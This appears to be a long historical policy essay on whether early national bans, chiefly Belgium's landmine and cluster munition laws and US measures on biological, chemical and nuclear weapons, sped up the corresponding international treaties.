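| March 1996 | 26 | Belgian committee debates the second bill |
| April 1996 | 34 | Canada announces a separate meeting |
| October 1996 | 50 | Ottawa conference |
| June 1997 | 97 | Brussels conference |
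| December 1997 | 122 | Signing of the treaty |

Belgian officials have described their country's role in the treaty generously. *Dixième anniversaire de la Convention sur l'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2007), a government notice on news.belgium.be, credits the Brussels conference with leading to the treaty's adoption. *Belgium relaunches its fight against anti-personnel mines*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the foreign minister's office called the Brussels Declaration the end of a decisive step on the treaty's twentieth anniversary. The Belgian Foreign Ministry counts the country among the treaty's initiators. The Brussels conference drew almost twice as many states as the Ottawa meeting eight months before. But by June 1997 the process already had a deadline, a draft and a venue for the final negotiations, and another member of the core group could have hosted the June meeting.

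### Whether other countries followed

Petrova's figures show that support for a ban grew hardly any faster after Belgium passed its law in March 1995. Eight states joined the supporters in the seven months up to March, and nine joined in the seven months after it. Only five more joined in the next five months. Support then rose sharply in April 1996, when eight states declared for a ban in a single month while the CCW talks in Geneva were visibly failing. These numbers are small, and support might have slackened earlier without Belgium's example. Still, the deadlock in the talks seems to explain why governments moved much better than the Belgian law does.

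Direct testimony would be stronger evidence than timing, but neither Borrie's account of the law nor the Belgian committee debates mention a foreign minister or negotiator who cited the law as a reason to change position. The closest thing to a foreign response in those debates came from the Netherlands. After the Belgian government had arranged to destroy two-thirds of its mines, the Dutch opened talks on destroying part of their own stock at the same time, and the planned contract came to include 180,000 Dutch mines. But the Belgian minister attributed the contract to NATO standards and said the government had decided on it independently of the law.

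Belgium advertised the law at the UN. Twelve days after the Ottawa conference, its ambassador, Reyn (1996), described the two Acts in *Lettre datée du 17 octobre 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général* and asked for the letter to circulate as a General Assembly document. This shows that Belgium wanted other states to notice its example, but not that any of them changed policy as a result.

The treaty's wording does not strengthen the case for Belgian influence either. The 1995 law defined a mine by its design to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and the treaty uses the same phrase, but both took it from the CCW's 1980 mine protocol. The treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, while the Belgian definition also included booby traps and any device adapted to work like a mine. Lallemand and Dardenne had in mind anti-tank mines reset to go off under a person's weight,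 and submunitions deliberately set to lie unexploded on the ground. Beaufays went further and thought the definition would allow the ban to cover anti-tank mines and submunitions in general.

The best argument for the law is that it helped the campaign for a treaty. Borrie calls it "a shot in the arm". Many of Belgium's NATO allies were determined to keep their mines, and the Belgian defence ministry had itself used alliance solidarity as an argument against a ban. After March 1995, campaigners could answer that one NATO member had banned the use of mines and remained in the alliance. The law may also have helped to raise expectations. If no government had demanded a total ban, diplomats could have presented the modest rules of May 1996 as a success, and Canada would have had less reason to look for another forum. Belgium helped make those rules look inadequate, but by then it was one of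 more than thirty governments demanding a total ban.

The reports and organisations that influenced Belgian politicians were also reaching politicians in other countries. Handicap International, which lobbied for the Belgian law, was one of the six founders of the international campaign. In the House committee, Beaufays cited a UNICEF report on children and mines, and Merckx-Van Goey spoke of refugees who were afraid to go home. The defence minister's representative mentioned Cambodia, where Belgian soldiers were clearing mines. Merckx-Van Goey also argued that the end of the Cold War had changed the military case. All of this could have produced support for a treaty in other countries even if the Belgian parliament had never voted.

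A realistic version of that possibility is that the House ran out of time before the May 1995 election and nothing else changed. Belgium would have gone to Vienna supporting a ban but without a statute of its own, like most of the other governments on Petrova's list. The talks failed even with the statute in force, so it is hard to see what would have gone differently. The new parliament was willing to tighten the 1995 law within a year, so it would probably have passed its own ban by 1996. Belgium could still have joined the core group and hosted the Brussels conference.

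The case for the 1995 law as a catalyst is therefore weak. The law probably encouraged campaigners and gave Belgium more authority when the country later helped steer the Ottawa Process. But the treaty would most likely have opened for signature in December 1997 without it, on much the same terms. The case for Canada's invitation is much stronger, because it created a deadline and a forum, neither of which any other government had offered.

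### The American moratorium as a first cause

The American export moratorium of 1992 came before the Belgian law, and its influence is easier to trace. Congress stopped exports, the American government asked the UN to endorse the same policy, and other exporters adopted it. There is no similar sequence for the Belgian law that shows which government acted next and why. The moratorium also began before the international campaign had much of an organisation, so it is harder to dismiss as a result of the campaign's success.

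Leahy still worked with campaigners, including the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, another of the six founders of the international campaign, so campaign members contributed to both the American and the Belgian measures. The moratorium also demanded much less than a ban. Clinton's goal of eventual abolition, with self-destructing mines in the meantime, gave cautious governments a respectable reason to go no further, and the Belgian defence ministry used it for that purpose in February 1995.

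The American law has a stronger claim than the Belgian one to be called the first cause of the treaty, because it helped make mines a subject of UN diplomacy and gave other governments an easy first step. But it did not commit the United States itself to a ban. At the Oslo negotiations in September 1997, the American delegation asked for an exception that would let the United States keep mines in Korea. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign.

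## Belgium's 2006 cluster munition law and the Convention on Cluster Munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty left cluster munitions lawful, although submunitions that fail to explode can kill people years later, as mines do. NATO aircraft dropped cluster bombs on Kosovo and Serbia in 1999, and American and British forces used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. That November, a group of NGOs, several of which had worked on the landmine campaign, founded the Cluster Munition Coalition. At first it asked only for a moratorium until governments had solved the humanitarian problems. In February 2005, one of its members, Handicap International, called for a worldwide ban.

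The Belgian law began with briefings about companies that made cluster munitions. According to Borrie, Handicap International's Belgian section and two other NGOs held them for journalists and financial institutions on 7 April 2005. Two Belgian arms companies, Forges de Zeebrugge and Mecar, immediately denied any part in the cluster munition business. A week later Philippe Mahoux, a Socialist senator who had worked for Médecins sans Frontières, introduced a bill to ban the weapons.

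### From Mahoux's bill to two laws

Mahoux's draft banned "bombes à fragmentation" (fragmentation bombs), the French-language press's poor translation of "cluster bombs". Most bombs throw out fragments, so it was unclear which weapons he meant. Handicap International learned of the bill from a parliamentary press release. Two of its staff then helped Mahoux's office rewrite it: Stan Brabant, who had worked on mine clearance in Afghanistan, and Kevin Bryant, a former British army engineer and landmine survivor.

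At the Senate's hearing on 28 June, defence ministry officials brought a large box of submunitions to argue that the subject was too complicated for a ban. They wanted to exempt submunitions that destroy or neutralise themselves, which they said would make it easier for Belgium to meet its NATO commitments. The senators refused. Isabelle Durant, a Green senator and a political rival of Mahoux, supported the bill and helped replace the term "fragmentation bombs" with "submunitions". The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 7 July.

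The House of Representatives took much longer. The Senate had not invited the arms industry to its hearing, and on 16 July the head of Forges de Zeebrugge went on state television to ask parliament to listen to him. By November several companies were warning of job losses in Wallonia, where most of them operated. The defence ministry stayed out of the argument this time. At a House hearing on 19 December the industry proposed exempting weapons with fewer than ten submunitions and a failure rate below 1 per cent. Handicap International replied that this would not prevent civilian casualties. The group had just taken journalists to Kosovo to see the damage, and more than 200,000 people had signed its petition.

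Far-right members, who shared the industry's concerns, blocked a vote on 25 January 2006 by filibustering. On 9 February workers from Forges de Zeebrugge demonstrated against the ban, the only such protest Borrie knows of anywhere. The House passed the bill unchanged on 16 February, by 112 votes to 2 with 22 abstentions. The leaders of the four main parties then introduced a second bill to narrow the first. It passed the House on 30 March and the Senate on 3 May, and the ban took effect on 9 June, according to the Monitor's *Belgium Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

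The bill's supporters had the 1995 landmine law in mind, and Borrie lists pride in that law as one reason for the new one. In *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*, Van der Maelen (2006) proposed to the House defence committee that Belgium first ban production and then work for a treaty, with the ministers for foreign affairs and development cooperation promoting the ban abroad. He believed this order had worked for landmines and credited Belgium's then foreign minister with the Mine Ban Treaty. He gave the minister too much credit, but his argument shows how one early ban can encourage a parliament to pass another. The committee also briefly considered a bill by Joseph Arens covering both cluster munitions and depleted uranium, until Arens asked for it to be considered separately.

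### What counted as a submunition

The first law took its definition of a submunition from international standards for mine clearance. It covered "any munition that, to perform its tasks, separates from a parent munition", including those designed to explode after their release. The number, size, accuracy and reliability of the submunitions made no difference, so a shell carrying two guided anti-tank charges was as illegal as a bomb that scattered hundreds of small explosives.

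The second law exempted submunitions that do not explode, such as those that make smoke or interfere with enemy electronics. It also exempted systems containing several munitions designed only to pierce and destroy armoured vehicles. Such a system had to have a controlled trajectory and destination and be unable to saturate a combat zone indiscriminately. Its munitions could explode only on impact, "if applicable", and never because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, a condition that excluded anything that worked like an anti-personnel mine.

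None of these conditions contained a number. "Several" munitions could mean two or fifty, and the law did not say how accurate a system had to be to avoid counting as one that saturated an area. Petrova, whose analysis Borrie quotes at length, argues that this vagueness made agreement possible. The Socialists and Liberals, who governed together, had split bitterly over the first law. The second law let the companies argue that a future anti-tank weapon was legal, while still letting campaigners say that Belgium had banned cluster munitions. Petrova adds that NGOs could present Belgium abroad as a pioneer without drawing attention to the details, and that they did so at the CCW.

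### What Belgium gave up

Belgium had made cluster munitions but is not known to have used or exported them. According to the Monitor, Poudreries Réunies de Belgique, which had also made Belgium's landmines, produced an artillery shell with submunitions before 1990. Mecar and Forges de Zeebrugge were developing cluster munitions. The ban probably threatened their future products more than their current sales, which may explain why they fought so hard for an exemption and accepted a vague one.

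The army lost much more. It had destroyed 765 British-made cluster bombs in 2005, before the ban passed, but it still had 115,210 artillery shells containing more than ten million submunitions. The law gave the state three years to destroy them. A contractor in Italy finished destroying them in August 2010, about fourteen months late.

The law did not restrain Belgium's allies, and it gave those that wanted to keep cluster munitions little reason to change their plans. In 2011 the finance minister told the Senate that Belgium's commitments against certain weapons applied only to Belgian forces, and that the troops and equipment of other NATO members moved under NATO rules. An American diplomatic cable from December 2008 records a Belgian official saying that Belgium could accept another country's use of cluster munitions during a joint mission.

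### Norway's decision

Norway had been moving slowly towards a ban for several years. In June 2001 its parliament asked the government to support international efforts that might lead to one. In October 2002 two fighter jets on an exercise at Hjerkinn, a Norwegian firing range, each dropped a cluster bomb that missed its target area by at least 300 metres. The public reacted strongly, and the armed forces began to scrap their old air-dropped bombs the following year. They kept their artillery shells, which they called "cargo ammunition" and did not regard as cluster munitions. In 2004 Norway told the CCW that no more than 1 per cent of its submunitions could be duds.

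Norwegian policy changed considerably in 2005. In June the ethics council of the state's oil fund advised against investing in companies that made key parts of cluster weapons, and the government agreed, although Norway's own army held similar weapons. The September election brought in a coalition of the Labour, Socialist Left and Centre parties. In October, about four months before the Belgian House voted, the coalition promised in its programme to "work for the introduction of an international ban on cluster bombs". The new foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had led the Norwegian Red Cross.

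In March 2006 the Norwegian government set up a project on cluster munitions, directed by Steffen Kongstad, a diplomat who had worked on the Mine Ban Treaty. That spring Tormod Strand, a television journalist, and Grethe Østern of the NGO Norwegian People's Aid investigated the army's cargo ammunition. They found that the shells were cluster munitions, and that many contained the M85, an Israeli submunition that Britain had fired in Iraq. On 13 June the defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army could test them again.

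In the new tests, held in perfect conditions at Hjerkinn in September, 104 of 9,408 submunitions failed to explode. The failure rate of 1.11 per cent was only slightly above the limit, but by then Israel had used the M85 in its war with Hezbollah in southern Lebanon. Ove Dullum, a physicist at Norway's defence research institute, could not reconcile the test results with the reports from Lebanon, so he went there in late October. He concluded that between 5 and 10 per cent of the M85s had failed, although they had a self-destruct mechanism and many experts considered them the best of their kind. If the most reliable submunitions failed that often in war, a limit based on tests would not protect civilians.

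On 24 October, Støre told parliament that Norway would take the lead on an international prohibition, and on 3 November he and the defence minister extended the moratorium until one was in place. The CCW's review conference opened four days later. Britain negotiated a compromise there with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, under which the CCW would hold more discussions but no negotiations. As the conference was ending, Støre announced that Norway would start its own process.

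### Whether Belgium's law influenced Norway

Borrie writes that the Belgian law helped persuade Norwegian policymakers that they needed to act on their coalition's promise. He recorded more than ninety interviews for his history and took part in many of the talks, so his judgement is credible. The timing also fits his account, because Norway set up its special project the month after the vote in the Belgian House. This is better evidence than anything available for the 1995 law.

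The evidence that Belgium's law influenced Norway's decision is still weak. Borrie does not quote any Norwegian minister or official who gave the law as a reason, and his long chapter on the decision barely mentions the law. Garcia's similar claim relies on Borrie, so it is not independent evidence.

Norway's statement to the CCW in March 2006 suggests a more limited influence. Its delegation congratulated Belgium but explained that Norway preferred to "focus first on international law" and "then implement nationally", the reverse of Van der Maelen's plan. By November, however, the Norwegian government said that its moratorium would give it the credibility it needed to campaign for a ban. It agreed with the Belgians that a country should stop using a weapon before asking others to do so, but did not think it needed a statute for that.

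Influence also ran from Norway to Belgium. Gro Nystuen, who chaired the Norwegian oil fund's ethics council, spoke at the April 2005 briefings that led to Mahoux's bill. Handicap International and Norwegian People's Aid, the NGOs that did most to change policy in the two countries, both belonged to the Cluster Munition Coalition. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012) concludes that the Oslo Process emerged largely because NGOs and other non-state groups gathered evidence and changed how governments understood the weapon. On this account, the campaign helped bring about both the Belgian law and the treaty, though the law could also have helped the campaign.

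Diplomats from other countries did not take the law very seriously. Most were surprised to hear of it in Geneva in March 2006. Belgium was a NATO member and a former producer, but they saw it as a small country with a low profile on the issue and peculiar domestic politics. Belgium's own delegates seemed embarrassed and said little at the next CCW session in June. Belgium never joined the core group of governments that steered the Oslo Process, although it had belonged to the equivalent group for landmines. The Belgian Foreign Ministry nevertheless says that the country played a leading role in drafting the treaty. The Monitor describes a more modest role, in which Belgium took part throughout, hosted a regional conference in October 2007 and was among the first thirty countries to ratify.

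Norway's change of government looks much more important than the Belgian law. The previous government had shown little enthusiasm for leading an international effort, despite parliament's request in 2001. The new coalition had already promised to work for a ban when Belgium adopted its own, and several of its ministers and officials knew the subject from the Red Cross or the landmine campaign.

The war in Lebanon did more to persuade other governments. Landmine Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009) cites UN estimates that Israel fired some four million submunitions and that as many as a million failed to explode. In early September 2006 Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance centre there, showed CCW delegates photographs of submunitions in village centres, trees and houses. Reports from Lebanon helped convince New Zealand's defence and disarmament minister that such weapons should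 be outlawed. Participants disagree about whether the Oslo Process could have begun without the war. Before the war, Kongstad and his colleagues already doubted that the CCW would ever agree to a ban, but they needed other countries to join them, and the war made that easier.

The CCW's failure in November removed the main objection to starting separate talks. If the conference had agreed to negotiate a protocol, many of Norway's supporters would probably have stayed with the CCW, because several had asked for those negotiations. Twenty-five states had signed a declaration at the conference calling for an agreement to prohibit the worst cluster munitions, and Norway used the list of signatories as the first draft of its invitation list.

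If the filibuster of January 2006 had delayed the Belgian bill for a year, Norway would still have had the same government with the same promise, Israel would still have used the M85 in Lebanon, and the CCW would almost certainly have reached the same deadlock. Campaigners would have lost a useful example, and the Norwegian project might have started a few weeks later in the spring. That delay would not have mattered much, because the November conference largely determined when Norway could leave the CCW. The Belgian law probably encouraged a government that had already decided what it wanted, and there is little reason to think the treaty would have come later without it.

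### The Oslo Process and the treaty's definition

At the Oslo conference in February 2007, 46 of the 49 states present committed to a ban on "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording was deliberately unclear about whether this meant all cluster munitions or only some, so Britain and other countries that hoped to keep their newer weapons could take part alongside countries that wanted a total ban. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and attendance rose to 138 states at Vienna in December 2007.

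How to define a cluster munition was one of the hardest questions. The draft that states discussed in Lima exempted weapons whose submunitions detect and attack individual targets, and some governments also wanted to exempt weapons whose submunitions destroy themselves or meet a reliability standard. For the Vienna conference, the core group deleted the exemption and left a blank. Any government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to show that the weapon did not cause unacceptable harm. At the same conference, Norwegian researchers and the consultancy Colin King Associates presented a study of the M85 submunition, based partly on evidence from Lebanon, that refuted the claim that 99 per cent of M85s worked. Governments could no longer easily defend an exemption based on reliability or self-destruction alone.

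The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to amend the text, but no vote was needed. On 30 May, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Like the second Belgian law, it excludes munitions that only make smoke or produce electronic effects. It also exempts advanced weapons that meet five exact conditions, whereas the Belgian law described its exemption in general phrases.

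| Feature of the exempted weapon | Second Belgian law, 2006 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submunitions | "Several", with no upper limit | Fewer than ten explosive submunitions |
| Weight | No condition | More than 4 kilograms for each submunition |
| Targeting | Designed only to destroy armoured vehicles, with a controlled trajectory and destination | Each submunition designed to detect and engage a single target object |
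| Self-destruction | No condition | An electronic self-destruction mechanism in each submunition |
| If it fails to explode | A person's presence, proximity or contact must not set it off | An electronic feature in each submunition that deactivates it |

A weapon must meet all five of the treaty's conditions to be exempt from the ban. The Norwegian shells tested in September 2006 each held 49 submunitions, which is too many, so the treaty bans them however well their self-destruct mechanisms work. The conditions on number and weight are especially useful because an inspector can check them by opening one shell, which would not show whether a weapon could saturate a combat zone.

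Borrie calls the treaty's exemption "not dissimilar" to the Belgian one, but negotiators probably did not take it from Belgium. The Norwegian ethics council had already exempted advanced weapons with no more than ten submunitions in June 2005, before the Belgian House began work on Mahoux's bill. Dullum came up with the weight condition after long discussions with Østern, and according to Garcia the negotiators settled the clause at the last minute in Dublin. The limit of fewer than ten also matches what the Belgian arms industry had asked for in December 2005, but the industry wanted to combine it with a 1 per cent failure rate, and the treaty contains no failure rate.

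### Austria's ban and the ban on finance

Austria is the country most likely to have followed Belgium's example. Borrie reports that by November 2006 the Belgian law had inspired parliamentary initiatives in Austria and France. According to Landmine Monitor, Austria's foreign minister opened the Vienna conference in December 2007 by announcing that parliament was adopting a national ban. Borrie dates the Austrian law to early 2008, but it was an early ban on either date. Austria had joined the core group about a year before it passed the law and had been pressing for action at the CCW even longer, so the law cannot have brought it into the process, though it may have strengthened its position as a host and negotiator. The French government kept seeking exemptions until around the time of the Dublin conference, despite the interest in its parliament.

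In March 2007, after the Oslo Process had begun, Belgium became the first country to ban investment in companies that make cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines. There is little evidence of how much money Belgian banks withdrew. *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018), published by the campaign Stop Explosive Investments, warns that investment bans are ineffective unless somebody monitors compliance, and argues that they should cover funds that track a share index.

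Norway's oil fund is a rough comparison. It was one of the world's largest public investment funds when it excluded companies as big as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon in 2005. Borrie thinks this damaged their reputations more than their finances. Belgian banks probably had no greater effect on producers of that size.

Other countries later restricted investment too, including Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, which did so in the laws they passed to carry out the treaty. The treaty does not mention investment, so these countries may have drawn on Belgium's example. But they could also have got the idea from the NGOs, which had been pressing banks to withdraw since at least April 2005, or from the European Parliament, which called for a ban on such investments the same day the Belgian Senate passed Mahoux's bill.

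## States that gave up biological weapons, chemical weapons or nuclear tests before a treaty

The United States had far more to give up than Belgium did. It carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 by the US government's count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). In the 1960s it also held large stocks of biological and chemical weapons, so its rivals had a military reason to pay attention when it gave up any of these. But it acted through presidential decisions and a clause in a spending law. Most of the statutes that look like early bans on chemical or biological weapons came after the treaties.

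### Statutes that followed the treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Four well-known statutes have later dates.

| Statute | Treaty | Became law | Time after the treaty opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Biological Weapons Convention | February 1974 | 1 year 10 months |
| US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 | Biological Weapons Convention | May 1990 | 18 years 1 month |
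| Australian Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994 | Chemical Weapons Convention | February 1994 | 1 year 1 month |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1996 | 3 years 3 months |

These laws implemented the Biological Weapons Convention, so they do not support the claim that national statutes came first. The convention's text was already final when Britain passed its Act in 1974, but that Act is the easiest to misread because the convention entered into force only in March 1975. The American Act came fifteen years after the United States ratified the convention.

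Germany came closer to the Belgian pattern in November 1990, when it made developing, producing or trading in chemical weapons a crime, more than two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons factory at Rabta, and the scandal had embarrassed the government. Parliament mainly wanted to close the legal gap that exporters had used. The law probably had little effect on the treaty, because negotiators in Geneva had been drafting it for years and West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make chemical weapons on its territory.

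### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and the army could have argued that it could keep them. In February 1970 he renounced toxins too. The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

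The decision followed a six-month review by the National Security Council, which concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Germs take days to make people ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic can reach the attacker's own troops. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. *A Farewell to Germs*, a 2002 article by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, gives a detailed history of the review.

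The review's conclusion was incomplete, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a very large scale. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker suggests that officials feared poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon could encourage those countries to think the weapons were useless by giving them up, a message Tucker calls misleading. He adds that the United States was heavily criticized in 1969 for using herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon could answer some of that criticism by giving up germ weapons, which his generals did not need for the war.

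In July 1969 Britain had already proposed a convention that would ban biological weapons and leave chemical weapons for later. Its diplomats reasoned that armies valued chemical weapons more and would insist on strict inspections before giving them up. The Soviet Union objected to separating the two and put forward a draft covering both. Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft when he made his announcement, but the Soviet Union held to its position until March 1971, when it proposed a treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone. That August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

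The renunciation is therefore much more likely to have been a catalyst than either Belgian law. If the review had ended in a compromise that kept a small stock for retaliation, which some American military leaders supported, Britain would still have had its draft and the criticism over Vietnam would have continued. But the United States could hardly have sponsored a treaty outlawing weapons it meant to keep. The convention would probably have come later, or without one of the two countries that mattered most.

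The weak point in this argument is the sixteen months between Nixon's announcement and the Soviet change of position. Soviet leaders may have concluded that they could not get a combined treaty, or wanted an agreement to improve relations with Washington. Nixon's decision made a separate treaty possible but did not oblige the Soviet Union to accept one.

### The Soviet programme under the treaty

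The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but developed weapons. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

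The convention gave other countries no good way to find this out. It had no inspections, and a state that suspected a violation could only consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cheating was also hard to prove because the treaty allows biological agents in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. A culture that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be illegal in a weapons plant, and inspectors would have needed to judge how the scientists intended to use it.

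Nixon's decision may have made the lack of inspections easier to accept. Governments usually insist on inspections because they will give up a weapon only if their rivals do the same. The United States had already decided to disarm whatever the Soviet Union did, so it would lose little militarily if the Soviet Union cheated, and it could sign a treaty that it could not check. Moving first helped produce a treaty quickly, but it also removed the United States' strongest reason to hold out for one with inspections.

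It did not reassure everyone in Moscow either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. Nixon could not prove otherwise to people who expected deception. He opened some former weapons laboratories to civilian research, but staff in the Soviet programme knew this proved little because many of their own laboratories looked civilian.

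The convention still had some value. The American stocks were gone, and many other countries joined and never built biological weapons. From 1995, states tried to add inspections through a protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

### The American chemical weapons law of 1985

Chemical weapons took two more decades. Lena Trabucco recounts in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but did not cover stockpiles or transfers, and that many states joined it with large reservations. A common reservation allowed a state to use gas against an enemy that had used it first, so an army could keep gas for retaliation without breaking the protocol.

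In November 1985 the US Congress ordered the destruction of the country's existing stock of lethal chemical weapons by September 1994. It tied the destruction to the purchase of new binary weapons, so the law did not amount to a ban. Binary weapons are safer to store and move because they keep two less poisonous chemicals apart until the shell or bomb is on its way to the target, when the chemicals combine into nerve gas. The old munitions were ageing and some leaked, so the army would have needed to get rid of many of them anyway. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons in December 1987, having made none since 1969.

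The 1985 law was therefore a plan to modernise the arsenal. It may have made a treaty harder to reach at first, since other governments saw a country preparing to fight with gas for decades. Its defenders argued that new weapons would give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. Moscow did become more flexible. In 1987 it announced that it had stopped production, and it accepted inspections at short notice. But Mikhail Gorbachev was making similar concessions on other weapons at the time.

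The American steps that helped the treaty came in 1990 and 1991. In June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut each side's stock to 5,000 tons. The agreement never entered into force, but it ended production of the binary weapons. In May 1991, a few weeks after the war against Iraq, in which coalition troops had carried gas masks, Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons entirely, even for retaliation, once a convention took effect. He also dropped the American demand to keep 2 per cent of the stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined.

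That demand had been an obstacle because countries without chemical weapons had little reason to accept a treaty under which the United States could keep some and they could never have any. Bush's promise probably sped up the negotiations, and delegates finished the text in September 1992. Unlike Nixon, who gave up biological weapons unconditionally, Bush made his promise as part of the negotiations, offering to give up chemical weapons when the treaty entered into force.

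The Chemical Weapons Convention bans production, possession and transfer, and it set up an organisation with intrusive inspection powers. States that give up a weapon their armies value tend to want proof that others are doing so too, which may explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition in July 2023, almost 29 years after the original deadline that Congress set in 1985.

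### The nuclear testing law of 1992, clause by clause

The third American case, a pause in nuclear testing, comes closest to an early ban because Congress wrote it into a statute. But Congress was responding to pauses that other countries had already begun. The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests in October 1991, Russia continued the pause, and France followed in April 1992.

The US Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, named after three senators, was attached to a bill that funded energy and water projects. Marsh (1993) describes its terms in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the US Navy. The first clause barred the use of funds from any law, in 1993 or any later year, for nuclear tests that the amendment did not allow. The next clause stopped all underground tests from the end of September 1992 until 1 July 1993.

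Limited testing could then resume for a little over three years. The government could run up to five tests a year and fifteen in all, mainly to add modern safety features to warheads, such as explosives that do not go off in a fire. Only warheads that would still be in the active stockpile at the end of September 1996 qualified. Marsh points out that the energy department therefore could not test a safer warhead unless the armed forces had committed to deploying it. One test in each reporting period could check a weapon's reliability, if the President certified that the test was vital to national security. Congress could block any of these tests by joint resolution.

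Another clause required the President to report to Congress every year with a schedule for resuming talks with Russia and a plan for a multilateral test ban by 30 September 1996. After that date the United States could not test at all "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", which would end the prohibition.

Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992 but objected to its limits on nuclear testing. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), he said they would make American testing depend on another country's actions instead of on American security needs, and he promised to seek a new law that allowed a modest number of tests. He also welcomed the bill's money for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. He lost the presidential election the following month.

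Congress changed the exception several times before the final text. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group that records how legislators vote, describes two earlier versions. In June, the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium that would end if the President certified that a former Soviet republic had conducted a test. The exception in the version that the Senate passed by 68 to 26 in August named the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association that Russia and other former republics had formed, according to LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*.

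| Version | Whose test would end the ban | Effect of the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| House, June 1992 | A former Soviet republic, if the President certified it | None, as the one-year moratorium would have expired |
| Senate, August 1992 | The Commonwealth of Independent States | None |
| Final law, October 1992 | Any foreign state | The ban ended |

The difference looked small in 1993. Marsh thought the final wording might technically let the United States respond to a test by France, China or a developing country, but that only a Russian test would make this politically possible. He was right about the politics. China tested in October 1993 and France in 1995, both before the exception applied, and President Clinton kept extending the moratorium. The United States conducted none of its fifteen permitted tests. After India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, no law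 prohibited American underground tests, but successive presidents still chose not to test.

A single nuclear test by a country with a small arsenal was enough to end the American ban permanently, because Congress had included no procedure for restoring it. The Senate's wording would have kept the law in force unless Russia tested. The drafters of a conditional AI law would also have to choose which countries' actions could end the ban.

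### From the law to the test ban treaty

In the law, Congress asked for a plan to achieve a test ban by 30 September 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September, six days before that deadline.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, created another deadline because it was due to expire in 1995 unless its members extended it. Marsh reports that a group of members had made an extension conditional on a test ban. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, considers American support for a test ban crucial to the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. The members also agreed in 1995 to finish the test ban by the end of 1996. By then the American date had become an international one, but pressure from countries without nuclear weapons might have produced a similar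 date even if Congress had not set one.

The law also affected the talks while they were under way. In 1996 two senators proposed an amendment that would have made it easier to resume testing. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record, a White House official warned that this could delay or derail the negotiations. In a statement also printed there, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, said the moratorium had made "a significant contribution" to American efforts against nuclear proliferation. Both were defending their own government's policy, but they were involved in the decisions, and testimony of that kind is missing for the Belgian landmine law.

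If Congress had cut funding for the particle accelerator, Bush might have vetoed the whole bill. The attitudes of Russia, France and the non-nuclear states would have been the same, but American tests would probably have resumed that autumn. Clinton, who took office in January 1993, favoured a test ban and could have started negotiations anyway. But he would have had to stop a testing programme that was already running and that the weapons laboratories defended. Russia might also have restarted its own tests. Marsh feared that a coalition of communists and nationalists would force the Russian government to do so. The treaty would probably have come later, so it is reasonable to call the 1992 law a catalyst.

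The negotiators still needed consensus, since any member of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva could block a text. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that the talks ended without unanimity on 9 August 1996. India, the main objector, wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September.

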